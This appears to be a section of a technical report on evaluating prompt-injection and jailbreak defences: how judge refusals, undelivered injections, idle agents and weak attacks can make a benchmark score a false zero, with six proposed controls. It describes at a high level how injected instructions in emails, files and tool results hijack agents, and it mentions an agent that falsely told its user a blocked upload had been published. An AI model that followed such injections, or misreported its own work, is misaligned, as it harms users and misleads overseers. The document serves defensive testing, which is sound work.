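Missing verdicts are unlikely to be random. A judge model with safety training probably refuses most often to grade the most harmful replies, which are the real successes. If it refused to grade 30% of the successes, its sensitivity would be at most 70%, even if it graded the rest correctly. Mu used an uncensored judge model to reduce such refusals.

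Dropping missing verdicts from the calculation also hides them. Huang and colleagues' results for StrongREJECT fit a set of 314 replies with 70 successes, not 330 with 73, so 16 verdicts, including three on real successes, seem to have been dropped. Even if the judge had recorded those three successes, it would have missed most of the 73. In a test with only a few successes, losing three could reduce the recorded number to zero.

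If a reply is truncated, the judge can return a confident verdict without having seen the harmful part. Gao's harness gave the judges only the first 512 tokens of each reply (a token is a word or part of one), and Wan and colleagues gave the HarmBench classifier only the first 1,500 characters. Either limit could cut off all the harmful material in a reply that opens with a long harmless preamble. To test for this, an experimenter can take a reply that the judge correctly records as a success, add enough harmless text at the start to push the harmful material past the limit, and submit it again.

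A benchmark also needs a rule about timing, because some guards check a reply while the model is writing it. When Cunningham and colleagues tested such guards on stored jailbreaks, they counted an attack as stopped if the guard raised an alarm at any point, even though some of the harmful text might already have appeared. They note that this rule may understate the ASR.

The harness should put missing replies and missing verdicts in their own category. In garak, judges can return "None" instead of a score, which makes this possible. Its test model Nones returns nothing for every prompt, so a trial run with it shows how the harness counts missing replies. If the judge records k successes in n attacks and gives no verdict on m others, the observed ASR lies between k / n and (k + m) / n. With 100 attacks, no recorded successes and 12 missing verdicts, the range is 0% to 12%, and someone should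 read the 12 replies before reporting 0%.

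## Whether the injection arrived and the agent could act

An agent test can produce an ASR of zero even when the judge works perfectly. The injected text may never have reached the agent, the agent may have been unable to carry out the attacker's goal, or the agent may have done nothing for either the attacker or the user. These faults are easy to check for, and in several recent studies, checking for them changed the interpretation of a low ASR.

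### How AgentDojo tests an agent

*AgentDojo* (2024) started with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. Each security test combines a user task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask for a summary of unread emails, while the attacker wants the agent to send calendar entries to an outside server. The harness puts the attacker's instruction into placeholders in the environment where text from outsiders would normally appear, such as the body of an email.

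The agent starts with only the user's request. When it calls the tool that reads the mailbox, the result contains the attacker's instruction among ordinary content. The agent continues until it considers the task finished. Short functions then check the environment for signs of the attacker's goal, such as a transfer to a particular account. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this avoids the unreliability of a language-model judge.

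Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests, includes a version of *AgentDojo* that reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present. Utility under attack is the same share with the injections in place. Security records whether the agent avoided carrying out the attacker's goal.

An agent that answers "Done" to every request without calling a tool gets a perfect security score because it never does what the attacker wants. Its clean-run utility, which should be close to zero, reveals that it isn't doing the user's tasks.

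The table lists controls for an agent test.

| Control | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Log the text that enters the model's context | The injected text is there | The attack never arrived |
| Carry out the attacker's actions by script | The checker records a success | A tool is missing or the checker is faulty |
| Give the agent the attacker's goal as a user request | The agent completes it | The agent can't do it, or refuses to |
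| Run the user task with the injection removed | The agent completes the task and the checker records no attack | The agent is idle, or the checker raises false alarms |
| Run an agent that does nothing | No attacks recorded and no user tasks completed | The utility score rewards inaction |

### Checking that the text arrived

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed the same injections in the result of one of an agent's first five tool calls, with 20 tasks at each position. For an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the ASR fell from 60% at the first position to zero at the fourth and fifth. The last column is calculated from Rashidi's counts.

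| Position of the injection | Attack succeeded | Agent reached it and resisted | Agent never reached it | ASR | ASR where the agent reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0 of 1 |

The ASR drops by two thirds between the first and second positions, but most of the drop comes from agents that finished the task before reaching the injection. Among agents that reached it, the ASR hardly changes. The two zeros come from only five runs in which the agent could have been attacked. Every task needs three tools, so an agent reaches a fourth or fifth result only if it makes unnecessary calls.

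Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero at every position. With the injection in the first result, it made no tool call in 9 of the 20 runs. In one of these, the user had asked about the week's meetings, and the agent described them without opening the calendar. Only the other 11 runs can be evidence of resistance, and even that may be too many. Rashidi used the number of tool calls to infer whether the injection had arrived, so an agent that called a different tool first would count as having read it. Searching the model's context for the injected text would be more reliable.

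A spending cap can lower ASR, just as an idle agent can. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models as command-line agents, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR, 3.2%. They warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending cap had cut its runs short. The same model's ASR was 11.4% under their rule-based checker, which looks for traces such as changed files. They also disclose that 972 of their 41,824 attacked runs (2.3%) recorded no call to a model. If most of those runs belonged to one model, they would badly distort its score.

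Some studies report separately whether the attacker's text reached the model. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs. Its rule-based judge counted 5.6% as full successes and 2.0% as partial successes. The agent explicitly refused in 68.4%. In another 21.6%, the text reached the model but the judge found neither full nor partial success. The assessment treats these runs as good candidates for manual review because failed delivery can't explain why no attack was recorded.

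A test can be uninformative even when the injection reaches the model. In *SearchInject* (2026), all 104 planted instructions appeared among the top five search results that the model received, and a defence that quarantines suspicious results removed 83 of these instructions. But the judge confirmed no successful attack even without the defence. Because of this floor effect, the experiment can't show that removing the text prevented any attacks.

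When Singh and Srinivasa adapted three of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the injection reached the agent in only four of six attacked runs. The agent sent money to the attacker in all four. In the other two, the user had asked for a summary of spending, and the agent never called the tool that lists transactions. The ASR was 67% overall and 100% in the runs where the injection arrived.

*MetaPI* sensibly reports both the overall rate and the rate among delivered attacks. The overall rate includes how often the agent encounters the injection, which also matters in deployment. The rate among delivered attacks is a better measure of resistance, but it covers only runs in which the agent was active enough to reach the text, and those may not be typical.

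### Checking that the attack is possible

An attacker's goal may require a tool or permission that the agent doesn't have. In their main experiments, Singh and Srinivasa planted a fake secret in a settings file and deliberately let the agent read it. If they had blocked the read, attacks on the secret would have been impossible, and every defence would have looked more effective than it was.

According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo's developers check whether an agent can carry out each attacker's goal by running the goal by itself, as if the user had asked for it. If an agent can't send the calendar to an outside server when its user asks, its failure to do so for an attacker isn't evidence of resistance. A model might also refuse a suspicious request from its user, so when this check fails, evaluators still need to read the log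 to see whether the agent refused or was unable to act.

Carrying out the attacker's actions by script removes the model from the test. The script calls the tools with the attacker's arguments, and the checker should then record a success. If a tool is missing, the script stops with an error. If the script finishes but the checker records no success, the checker would also miss a real attack.

A script should also try near misses. One of AgentDojo's banking attacks asks for a transfer to the attacker that includes the account number of someone the user recently had pizza with. Singh and Srinivasa found that, because of an error in one line of code, the checker accepts any transfer to the attacker, whatever it includes. In all four successes they recorded, the agent had included the wrong account number. A scripted transfer with an empty message would have exposed the error, which a script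 of the correct attack would have missed.

The same test has a second fault. The function that should look up the pizza companion's account number returns the word "me". This makes no difference now because the checker ignores the message. If someone fixed only the first fault, the checker would probably look for "me" in the message and reject a transfer with the right account number, so an inflated score would become a false zero. Rerunning the scripts after every repair would be worthwhile.

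Running the same task without the injection checks for false alarms. In *Silent Egress* (2026), an agent reads web pages that tell it to send data to an attacker's server. It did so in 88% of runs when it fetched the injected page directly. In 120 runs with harmless pages, it never contacted that server, so chance contacts can't explain the 88%. Inspect Evals' version of AgentDojo has a setting that removes the injections, so this control takes only one extra run.

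### What an agent scores for doing nothing

Clean-run utility exposes an idle agent only if doing nothing scores badly, which isn't always the case. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, includes some airline requests that are meant to be impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty replies. The benchmark counted those replies as successes on the impossible tasks, so the agent scored 38% on the airline set. A GPT-4o agent that could look up bookings and read the ticket rules scored 35%.

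If a prompt-injection test used those tasks to measure utility, a defence that stopped the agent working altogether might lower clean-run utility by only seven points, from 45% to 38%. Running the do-nothing agent first gives a baseline for measuring utility.

Zhu and colleagues drew up an Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch such problems. It covers task validity, which means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability under test, and outcome validity, which means that the check passes only if the agent completed the task. They also recommend an automatic solver to show that each task can be done. For user tasks, this serves the same purpose as scripting the attack. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had faults in task validity and seven had faults in outcome validity. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate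 of performance by 33 percentage points.

The problem still occurs in one of Singh and Srinivasa's tasks, where the user asks the agent to add a note to a status file and the utility check is that the file isn't empty. They acknowledge that an agent that did nothing would pass, because the file already contains a heading.

### Defences that stop the agent from acting

A defence can make an agent almost stop calling tools. An independent researcher fine-tuned several open models to resist injections, rewarding responses that resisted and penalising those that called the attacker's tool. Mistral Nemo's resistance rose by 82 percentage points. The researcher then removed the injections from 89 test prompts and ran them again. The original model called a tool on 65 of these clean prompts, and the fine-tuned model on 1. The model probably learned to stop because calling no tools avoided the penalty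 just as well as calling the right one.

Llama-3.1-8B went through the same training, and its resistance rose from 22% to 84%. On the clean prompts it still acted every time. On 90 attacked prompts, it called the tool the user needed in 73 cases, refused in 3 and followed the injection in 14. The gain in resistance looked similar for the two models, and only the clean prompts showed that one gain was real and the other came from giving up on tools. (This check recorded whether the model acted, but not whether it got the task right.)

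Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, accepts a defence only if it passes a similar check. CounterSteer changes a model's internal activity while it reads tool results, so that the model is less likely to treat them as instructions. When no attack is present, the defended model must not fail to act more often than the undefended model, so a defence that reaches an ASR of zero by preventing the model from acting fails the check. The limit is one-sided because only extra inaction can make a defence look more secure than it is.

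The rule doesn't cover cases where the undefended model always acts, because there is then no rate to compare with. Russinovich set no limit for these cases in advance, but the defended models failed to act at most 5.8% of the time, and someone read each flagged reply. On AgentDojo, CounterSteer cut the share of successful attacks from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9% across five models, while the models kept 93–100% of their clean-run utility. Russinovich also measured other defences on the more capable models. Those with lower attack success rates than CounterSteer either lost 22–89% of that utility or required retraining the model.

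The undefended agent also has to be capable enough at ordinary tasks for the comparison to be informative. Llama-3.1-8B completed only 13 to 15 of 56 AgentDojo tasks without an attack, so Russinovich left it out of comparisons between defences.

A defence can reduce utility without clearly reducing the ASR. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent, the privilege-checking defence, to agents that type shell commands. With GPT-4o-mini, this version blocked so much of the agent's work that the share of user tasks completed fell from 54% to 17%, but the ASR fell only from 46.5% to 43%, well within the margin of error.

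### Ignoring injected text and processing it

An agent that completes its tasks may still be avoiding attacks by discarding part of what it reads. Suppose a user wants some product reviews translated into Spanish, and one review contains an instruction to ignore the others and call the product terrible. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. The model can execute the instruction by writing only that the product is terrible, process it by translating it like the rest of the text, or ignore it by leaving it out. The last two outcomes affect ASR in the same way, although leaving the instruction out gives the user an incomplete translation.

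An ordinary utility score can miss this too. The accompanying research note, *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), explains that the rest of the translation still reads fluently and nobody notices the missing sentence. Hermon and colleagues therefore wrote injections that contain something the task needs. In one test, the model has to list the universities in a document, and the injected sentence asks what state Stanford University is in. If the answer contains "California", the model executed the injection. If the list includes Stanford, the model processed the sentence as data. If neither appears, it ignored the sentence.

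This design also partly checks delivery, because the injected text must have reached the model if Stanford appears in the list. If Stanford is missing, the text may not have arrived.

SecFid's security score is the share of injections that the model did not execute, and its fidelity score is the share of needed content that the model kept. Two defences for Llama-3.1-8B have almost the same security but very different fidelity. SecAlign, which retrains the model, scores 99.3% on security and 73.9% on fidelity. Defensive Tokens, which adds special tokens to the prompt, scores 98.1% on security and 46.3% on fidelity. Of 574 injections that the undefended model had executed, the model with SecAlign processed 54% as data and dropped 37%. With Defensive Tokens, it processed 27% as data and dropped 60%.

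In 252 scenarios with tool-using agents, security ranged from 94% to 100% and fidelity from 32% to 73%, so the agents would be hard to tell apart on security alone. Whether low fidelity is a fault depends on the job. A translation service has to keep every sentence, but the operator of a payments agent may be happy for it to drop anything that resembles a command. Hermon and colleagues also show that training can change the trade-off between security and fidelity. When they trained the SecAlign model to prefer processing over ignoring, its fidelity on an editing task it hadn't trained on rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, and its security stayed above 99%.

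### A sandbox that stopped the attacks and half the work

Singh and Srinivasa's main experiments combine most of these controls. A coding agent works on small tasks in a folder of files, some of which contain injected instructions. The attacker wants it to send out the fake secret or change a protected file. Some of the harmless tasks require the agent to upload a report to an approved service.

The study compared five setups. A guard checks each action the agent proposes. A sandbox cuts off the network and makes the protected files read-only. A mediator outside the sandbox sends the agent's requests if the guard has approved them. The last setup also checks the content of those requests. A pilot had 110 runs and a larger experiment had 300.

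| Setup | Pilot: harmful attack runs (of 14) | Pilot: benign tasks completed (of 8) | Larger: harmful attack runs (of 36) | Larger: benign tasks completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Guard | 2 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| The same with a content check | 0 | 8 | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox is the only setup with no harm in either experiment, so it would rank first on ASR alone, but it is also the only one that lost benign tasks. In the larger experiment, all 12 runs that needed an upload failed and all 12 that needed no upload succeeded, so the agent was working normally apart from the network. The lack of harm therefore wasn't due to an idle agent, but part of the protection comes from removing network access that the user also needs. The mediator restored every upload, but some of the harm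 also returned.

Without a defence, only 7 of 14 attack runs in the pilot and 12 of 36 in the larger experiment did any harm. Most of the harmless runs in the sandbox would therefore probably have been harmless without it.

Singh and Srinivasa measured harm by saving the requests that reached local servers, which stood in for the outside services, and by comparing the protected files before and after each run. They did not use the defences' own logs of blocked actions, because a log can show a block on one route while the data leaves by another.

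Measuring delivery also mattered for utility. In the benign upload tasks, the sandboxed agent wrote its report correctly and only the upload failed. Checking only the files would have passed all 14 of those runs and given the sandbox scores of 8 out of 8 and 24 out of 24. The agent's own account was also unreliable. In a later experiment, a defence blocked four uploads, and each time the agent told the user that it had published the report.

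Completing the user's task isn't evidence that an agent resisted the attack, either. In the pilot, the agent passed the utility check in all 70 attack runs, including the 11 that did harm. Conversely, six of the attacked tasks in the larger experiment count as complete only if the agent changes a protected file, so a defence that protects the file lowers the utility score.

In a separate set of 72 runs, the checker missed three disclosures, one in a run with no defence and two in runs with only the guard. Singh and Srinivasa had fixed the checker's rules before the runs began, and they found the missed cases afterwards by examining the saved requests. Each setup had six attack runs. The corrections raised the number of harmful runs from 5 to 6 without a defence and from 2 to 4 with the guard. The share of attacks that the guard stopped falls from 60% to 33%, calculated as 1 − G/N, where G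 is the number of harmful runs with the guard and N is the number without a defence. Singh and Srinivasa report both sets of counts, and they could recover the missing cases only because they had kept the delivered data.

The same runs show that a utility score can have a floor effect. Under the looser of two checks, the agent completed 4 of 6 benign tasks without a defence and 2 with the sandbox. Under the stricter check, it completed 2 in every setup, which made it look as if the defences had not reduced utility. The stricter check was rejecting harmless output because of how the agent had written its line breaks, even with no defence running.

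Line breaks caused trouble again when they tried a stricter defence that allowed only a few exact messages. It blocked both attacks, but also both harmless uploads. A scripted test had already confirmed that a correctly formatted message could get through, so the agent's formatting was probably the cause. After they changed the rule to accept other ways of writing a line break, both uploads succeeded and both attacks still failed. The attack results were the same for both versions of the defence, so only the harmless uploads revealed the problem.

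Another 80 runs used a commercial-style guard that asks a language model to review some of the agent's actions. The paper calls this model a judge, but it is part of the guard. In 12 attack runs, the model reached its output limit before giving a usable verdict, so the guard blocked the action by default. Singh and Srinivasa left those runs unscored instead of counting them as stopped attacks.

For the guard by itself, that left 8 of the 12 attack runs scored, with harm in 4. The ASR is 33% if the unscored runs are counted as safe, 50% if they are excluded, and 67% if they are all counted as harmful. When they replayed the reviewing model's inputs with a larger allowance, the model returned a clear verdict to block every time. They still left the original runs unscored, because the replay only shows what the guard could have decided with an allowance it didn't have in the test.

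## Whether the attack was strong enough to find a weakness

A null guard shows that an attack works on the unguarded model, but not that it would find a weakness in a guard that has one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran AgentDojo's standard attacks against two defences that change how the agent's prompt is laid out, and the ASR was as low as 1%. When a search program adapted the attacks to each defence, the ASR rose above 95% for both. A null-guard run wouldn't have revealed that the standard attacks were too weak to test these defences, because those attacks beat many undefended agents.

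To check whether an attack is strong enough, experimenters can run it against a control, a defence in which they have planted a weakness. If the attack can't find that weakness, its failure against the real defence is weak evidence that the defence works. Researchers developed this control for image classifiers, but nobody seems to have published a version for language-model guards.

### Planting a weakness in an image classifier

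An adversarial example is an image with changes that a person would hardly notice but that cause a classifier to mislabel it. If an attack program finds no adversarial examples, the classifier may be robust or the program may be too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed an "active test" to tell the two apart.

1. Take a test image and the largest change that the attacker may make to it.
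2. Make random altered copies. Some stay well inside the limit, and at least one is exactly at the limit.
3. Run the copies through every layer of the defended classifier except the last, and keep the output.
4. Train a new last layer that gives the original and the inner copies one label and the outer copies another. If it can't get every copy right, skip the image.
5. Run the original attack on the modified classifier. An adversarial example must exist, because each outer copy is within the limit and has a different label from the original.
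6. Repeat this for many images. The share on which the attack succeeds is its test score, and the pass mark is 0.95.

The test also needs a control, since a planted weakness may be too easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore run a random attack with about the same number of tries. If it does as well as the real attack, a high score is little evidence that the real attack is strong. They recommend starting with a very hard version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. An attack that doesn't reach that success rate on any version fails the test.

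Some image defences include a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, as a guard does. For these defences, the planted examples are ones the detector lets through. But the detector may rarely reject anything on the modified task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. A second, inverted test therefore requires the attack to find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that passes both tests must be taking the detector into account.

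Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, all of which later proved breakable. In 11 cases, the original attack scored below the pass mark. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two:

- The attack on one of them scored 0.04. Its code let parts of the classifier keep changing during the attack. Fixing this and allowing more steps raised the score to 1.0, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.
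- The attack on the other ignored the defence's detector and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack that targeted the detector scored 0.99 and cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test missed two faulty evaluations. In one, the attack program worked but used the classifier's predicted labels instead of the correct ones, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test didn't reveal this fault because the modified classifier labels every original image correctly. In the other, the planted weakness was too easy to find, since random guessing found it more than 75% of the time.

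A failed test isn't conclusive either. Four of the 13 improved attacks broke the defences but scored below the pass mark. Every defence in the study turned out to be weak, so the results can't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a strong defence. Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. The test also has to be rebuilt for defences with a different design.

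### Attacks that fail in suspicious ways

Researchers can detect some weak attacks without modifying the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them disrupted the gradient, the signal an attack program uses to work out how to change each pixel. Earlier attacks had failed because they lacked a usable signal. New attacks that worked around this problem broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

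They list five warning signs:

- An attack that changes the image in one step succeeds more often than one that refines its changes over many steps.
- An attack that can't see inside the classifier beats one that can.
- An attack that may change the image without limit doesn't always succeed.
- Random changes find adversarial examples that the attack misses.
- Allowing much larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

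In each case, the attacker has an advantage that should have helped but didn't. The same reasoning applies to attacks on language models. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only one type of technique, the model resisted in 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, so the 60% figure overstated the model's robustness.

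Nasr and colleagues report a similar result. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their search program succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants, who had only limited information about the target, collectively succeeded every time. The competition had more than 500 participants, so greater effort may explain part of the difference. Still, a tester who ran only the search program would have overestimated the strength of those defences.

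### What a planted weakness would need in text

In the closest published work on language models, researchers plant weaknesses in the models to test how well people or programs can find them. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest with five models that had secret triggers, strings that unlock harmful replies. With about 32,000 possible tokens for each of 15 positions, there were more than 10⁶⁷ combinations. Some teams found triggers very close to the planted ones, but no entry outperformed the planted triggers.

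In another contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, participants knew what harmful text a model could produce and had to recover the phrases that triggered it. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, found that recovering the planted phrase was much harder than finding some phrase that worked. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best methods scored about 0.17 for similarity to the planted phrases, compared with 0.14 for random guessing. A test for guards should therefore count any attack that gets through, as the image test does, even if it isn't the planted one.

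In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, to evaluate tools for auditing models. Audit success rates depended heavily on the training method used to implant the behaviour. How hard it is to find a weakness planted in a guard probably also depends on how the experimenter creates it, so planting several kinds would be safer.

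The simplest weakness to plant in a text guard would be an exemption. Suppose an experimenter changes a guard to let through any message about gardening, whatever else it contains, and then reruns the same attack program. For the result to be informative, the exemption would have to meet at least three conditions.

First, attacks that use the exemption must be able to succeed. In the image test, the planted example succeeds by construction. In text, an attack that gets past the guard still has to work on the target model, so the experimenter should write a few attacks about gardening and confirm that the judge records successes.

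Second, the exemption must be hard to find by luck but not impossible to find. If a share h of random rewrites of an attack would succeed through the exemption, a random attacker with k independent attempts has this chance of at least one success:

P(random attacker succeeds) = 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ

With 100 attempts, guessing has an almost 100% chance of finding the weakness if h is 1 in 10, so any attack would pass. If h is 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 10%, so an attack that succeeds 95% of the time must be doing much better than guessing. If the exemption required a long random password, even an excellent attack would fail.

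Third, the guard should give the attacker the same kind of feedback as before. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program each guard's confidence score, which it could use to improve its attacks. If the score stayed high until a message qualified for the exemption and then dropped to zero, the program would get no signal about which changes brought a message closer to qualifying. A score that fell gradually as messages came closer to the topic would make a fairer test. Zimmermann and colleagues took a similar precaution by keeping the modified classifier's scores in their original range.

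A fixed list of attacks would pass this test only if one of them happened to be about gardening. Such a list can't be used to search for new weaknesses, so the weaknesses it can reveal depend on who wrote it, when, and against which model.

### How a fixed list goes out of date

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released a jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent each of eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten using known jailbreaks. They reported results for 11 jailbreaks.

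Before the main test, they tried different settings of each jailbreak on about 15 other requests and three models, and kept the settings with the highest ASR. They sometimes couldn't reproduce a jailbreak's originally published ASR, partly because the definitions of success and the judges were different. Some of the jailbreaks were also several years old and had first been tested on models that may have been easier to break. Jailbreaks optimised against one model didn't always transfer to others.

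This kind of pilot is a useful positive control, but it shows only that the jailbreaks work on the pilot models. One of the three pilot models, a small Qwen model, was also among the eight in the main test. Maple and colleagues note that this overlap may have made that model look worse.

Across all eight models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for jailbreaks. The increase averaged about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. On three of those five, the jailbreaks produced fewer unsafe replies than the plain requests.

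That is a warning sign like those for image attacks, because a real attacker can always send the plain request. Maple and colleagues can't tell whether these models recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or gave replies that the judge misread, so the low rates are poor evidence that the models would resist a better attack.

The judge's errors make small differences even harder to interpret. On a set of replies labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, the earlier formula gives an observed ASR of at least 37.9%, even if every reply is safe. The benchmark's actual figures were 11.08% and 18.65%, so the judge must have flagged safe replies far less often in the main test than in the labelled set, but its error rates in the main test are unknown.

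MLCommons keeps the exact jailbreaks secret so that developers can't train their models to recognise them. This may keep the jailbreaks effective for longer, but the benchmark still doesn't revise a prompt and try again when the model refuses.

AgentDojo's standard attack, from 2024, seems to be growing outdated too. Damianakis and Psounis found that it succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios on the open model Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% on Claude Haiku 5.5. They cite 30.7% for an undefended GPT-4o-mini, although in a different setup. They argue that as models improve, a fixed benchmark increasingly measures how outdated its attacks are.

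### Why attackers who adapt get different results

Let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds against a given defence. A fixed list measures the average of s(a) over the attacks on the list. An attacker who adapts looks for the largest s(a) among all the attacks they can think of. If every attack on the list has s(a) = 0, the average is zero, but an attack that isn't on the list could still succeed.

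A defence's ASR can be much higher under adaptive attacks than under known attacks if developers used the known attacks to design or train it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with originally reported ASRs near zero. Their adaptive attacks achieved ASRs above 90% against most of the 12. Four of the defences were guards, and the ASR was above 90% against ProtectAI's guard, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had been counted only because they exploited the judge.

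These attackers had a large computing budget and, when attacking the guards, could see confidence scores that a real attacker often can't. The results show that the weaknesses existed but don't measure how quickly an outsider would find them.

Damianakis and Psounis compared attackers on Qwen3.6-35B, giving each the same computing budget. They counted a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeded, so extra attempts could only raise the rate. The best attacker, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections, broke 84.1% of scenarios within 41 attempts, compared with 10.4% for AgentDojo's single standard attack. Repetition explains only part of the gap, because the trained attacker broke 42.6% on its first attempt.

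An attacker with a high ASR may still test a defence narrowly. More than 99% of the trained attacker's successes shared one technique. A guard that recognised this technique might reduce the attacker's ASR to almost nothing while remaining vulnerable to other techniques. Damianakis and Psounis built an attacker, AutoPI, to try every technique in a published catalogue. In that mode it succeeded in only 42.9% of scenarios, but its successes covered 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 21 for the trained attacker. They recommend reporting this coverage alongside the ASR.

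### People against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan, a security company, ran with AI developers and government institutes. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack agents built on 13 models. They wrote the injected text themselves and could revise it after seeing the agent's response. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user.

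Participants made 8,648 successful attacks, about 3.2% of their attempts. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with "no sign of a plateau". A plateau would have suggested that participants were running out of attacks that worked. However, the steady rise doesn't prove that they kept finding new weaknesses, because they could reuse a successful attack in other scenarios.

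The percentages depend on the competition's rules. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, which made attacks easier than they usually are in practice. But the judges scored only the attempts participants submitted, so any unsubmitted success counted as a failure.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks on every model as a fixed list. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although they succeeded 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models. A tester who had collected attacks only from Qwen3 VL would have measured an ASR of zero for Claude Opus 4.5, even though people had successfully attacked it in 13 scenarios. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models.

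The public version of the list has this problem by design. To avoid helping real attackers, Gray Swan published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. Running them against one of those closed models should therefore give a score near zero, with or without a guard. To keep the test current, Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds by August 2026.

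Adaptive attackers can also be too weak. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the best attacker that Damianakis and Psounis tested broke 6 of 97 scenarios, only two more than AgentDojo's standard attack. The model may be robust, or none of the attackers may have been good enough. The attackers' high success rates on Qwen3.6-35B show that they can break a weaker model, but not that they would find a weakness in Claude Haiku 5.5 if it had one. Outside researchers can't plant a weakness in a closed model, but they could put a guard with a known weakness in front of a more compliant model and see which attackers find it.

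## Deciding whether a zero is saturation

Planting a weakness is the last of six controls for an attack benchmark and requires the most resources. A zero counts as saturation only if it passes all six, and a failure at any step shows which part needs repair.

### The six controls in order

| Step | Control | Predicted reading | Verdict if the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give the judge a planted success, such as a reply containing the secret or a script that carries out the attacker's actions | The judge records a success | Blind judge |
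| 2 | Log the text that reaches the guard and, with the guard removed, the target model | The attack appears in both logs | Undelivered attack |
| 3 | Run the legitimate tasks with no guard and no attack | The agent completes far more of them than an agent that does nothing | Inactive agent |
| 4 | Run the same attacks on the same target with a null guard | The ASR is well above zero | Floor effect |
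| 5 | Send the guard benign traffic of the kind it will screen | It blocks few benign inputs but most attacks | Blind guard |
| 6 | Run the attack program against a copy of the guard with a planted weakness | The program finds the weakness far more often than random guessing does | Weak attack |

The order matters because a failure at one step makes the later ones hard to interpret. A null-guard run could score zero because the judge misses successful attacks, the attack never reaches the agent, or the agent does nothing. Once the first three steps have ruled these out, the remaining explanation is that the target resists these attacks without a guard.

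A team short on time could start at step 4, since many successes there would make the first three steps largely unnecessary. But this shortcut would not catch partial faults, such as a judge that misses coded secrets or a harness that delivers only some of its attacks.

By step 5, the guard can't be letting everything through, because it would then have scored the same as the null guard. It could still be blocking everything, in which case its discrimination would be zero. But discrimination doesn't count the harm of blocking an injection that the target would have ignored. Such a block only stops a task that the target would have completed safely. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these injections from those the target would have followed, so it reports how often a guard blocks them separately.

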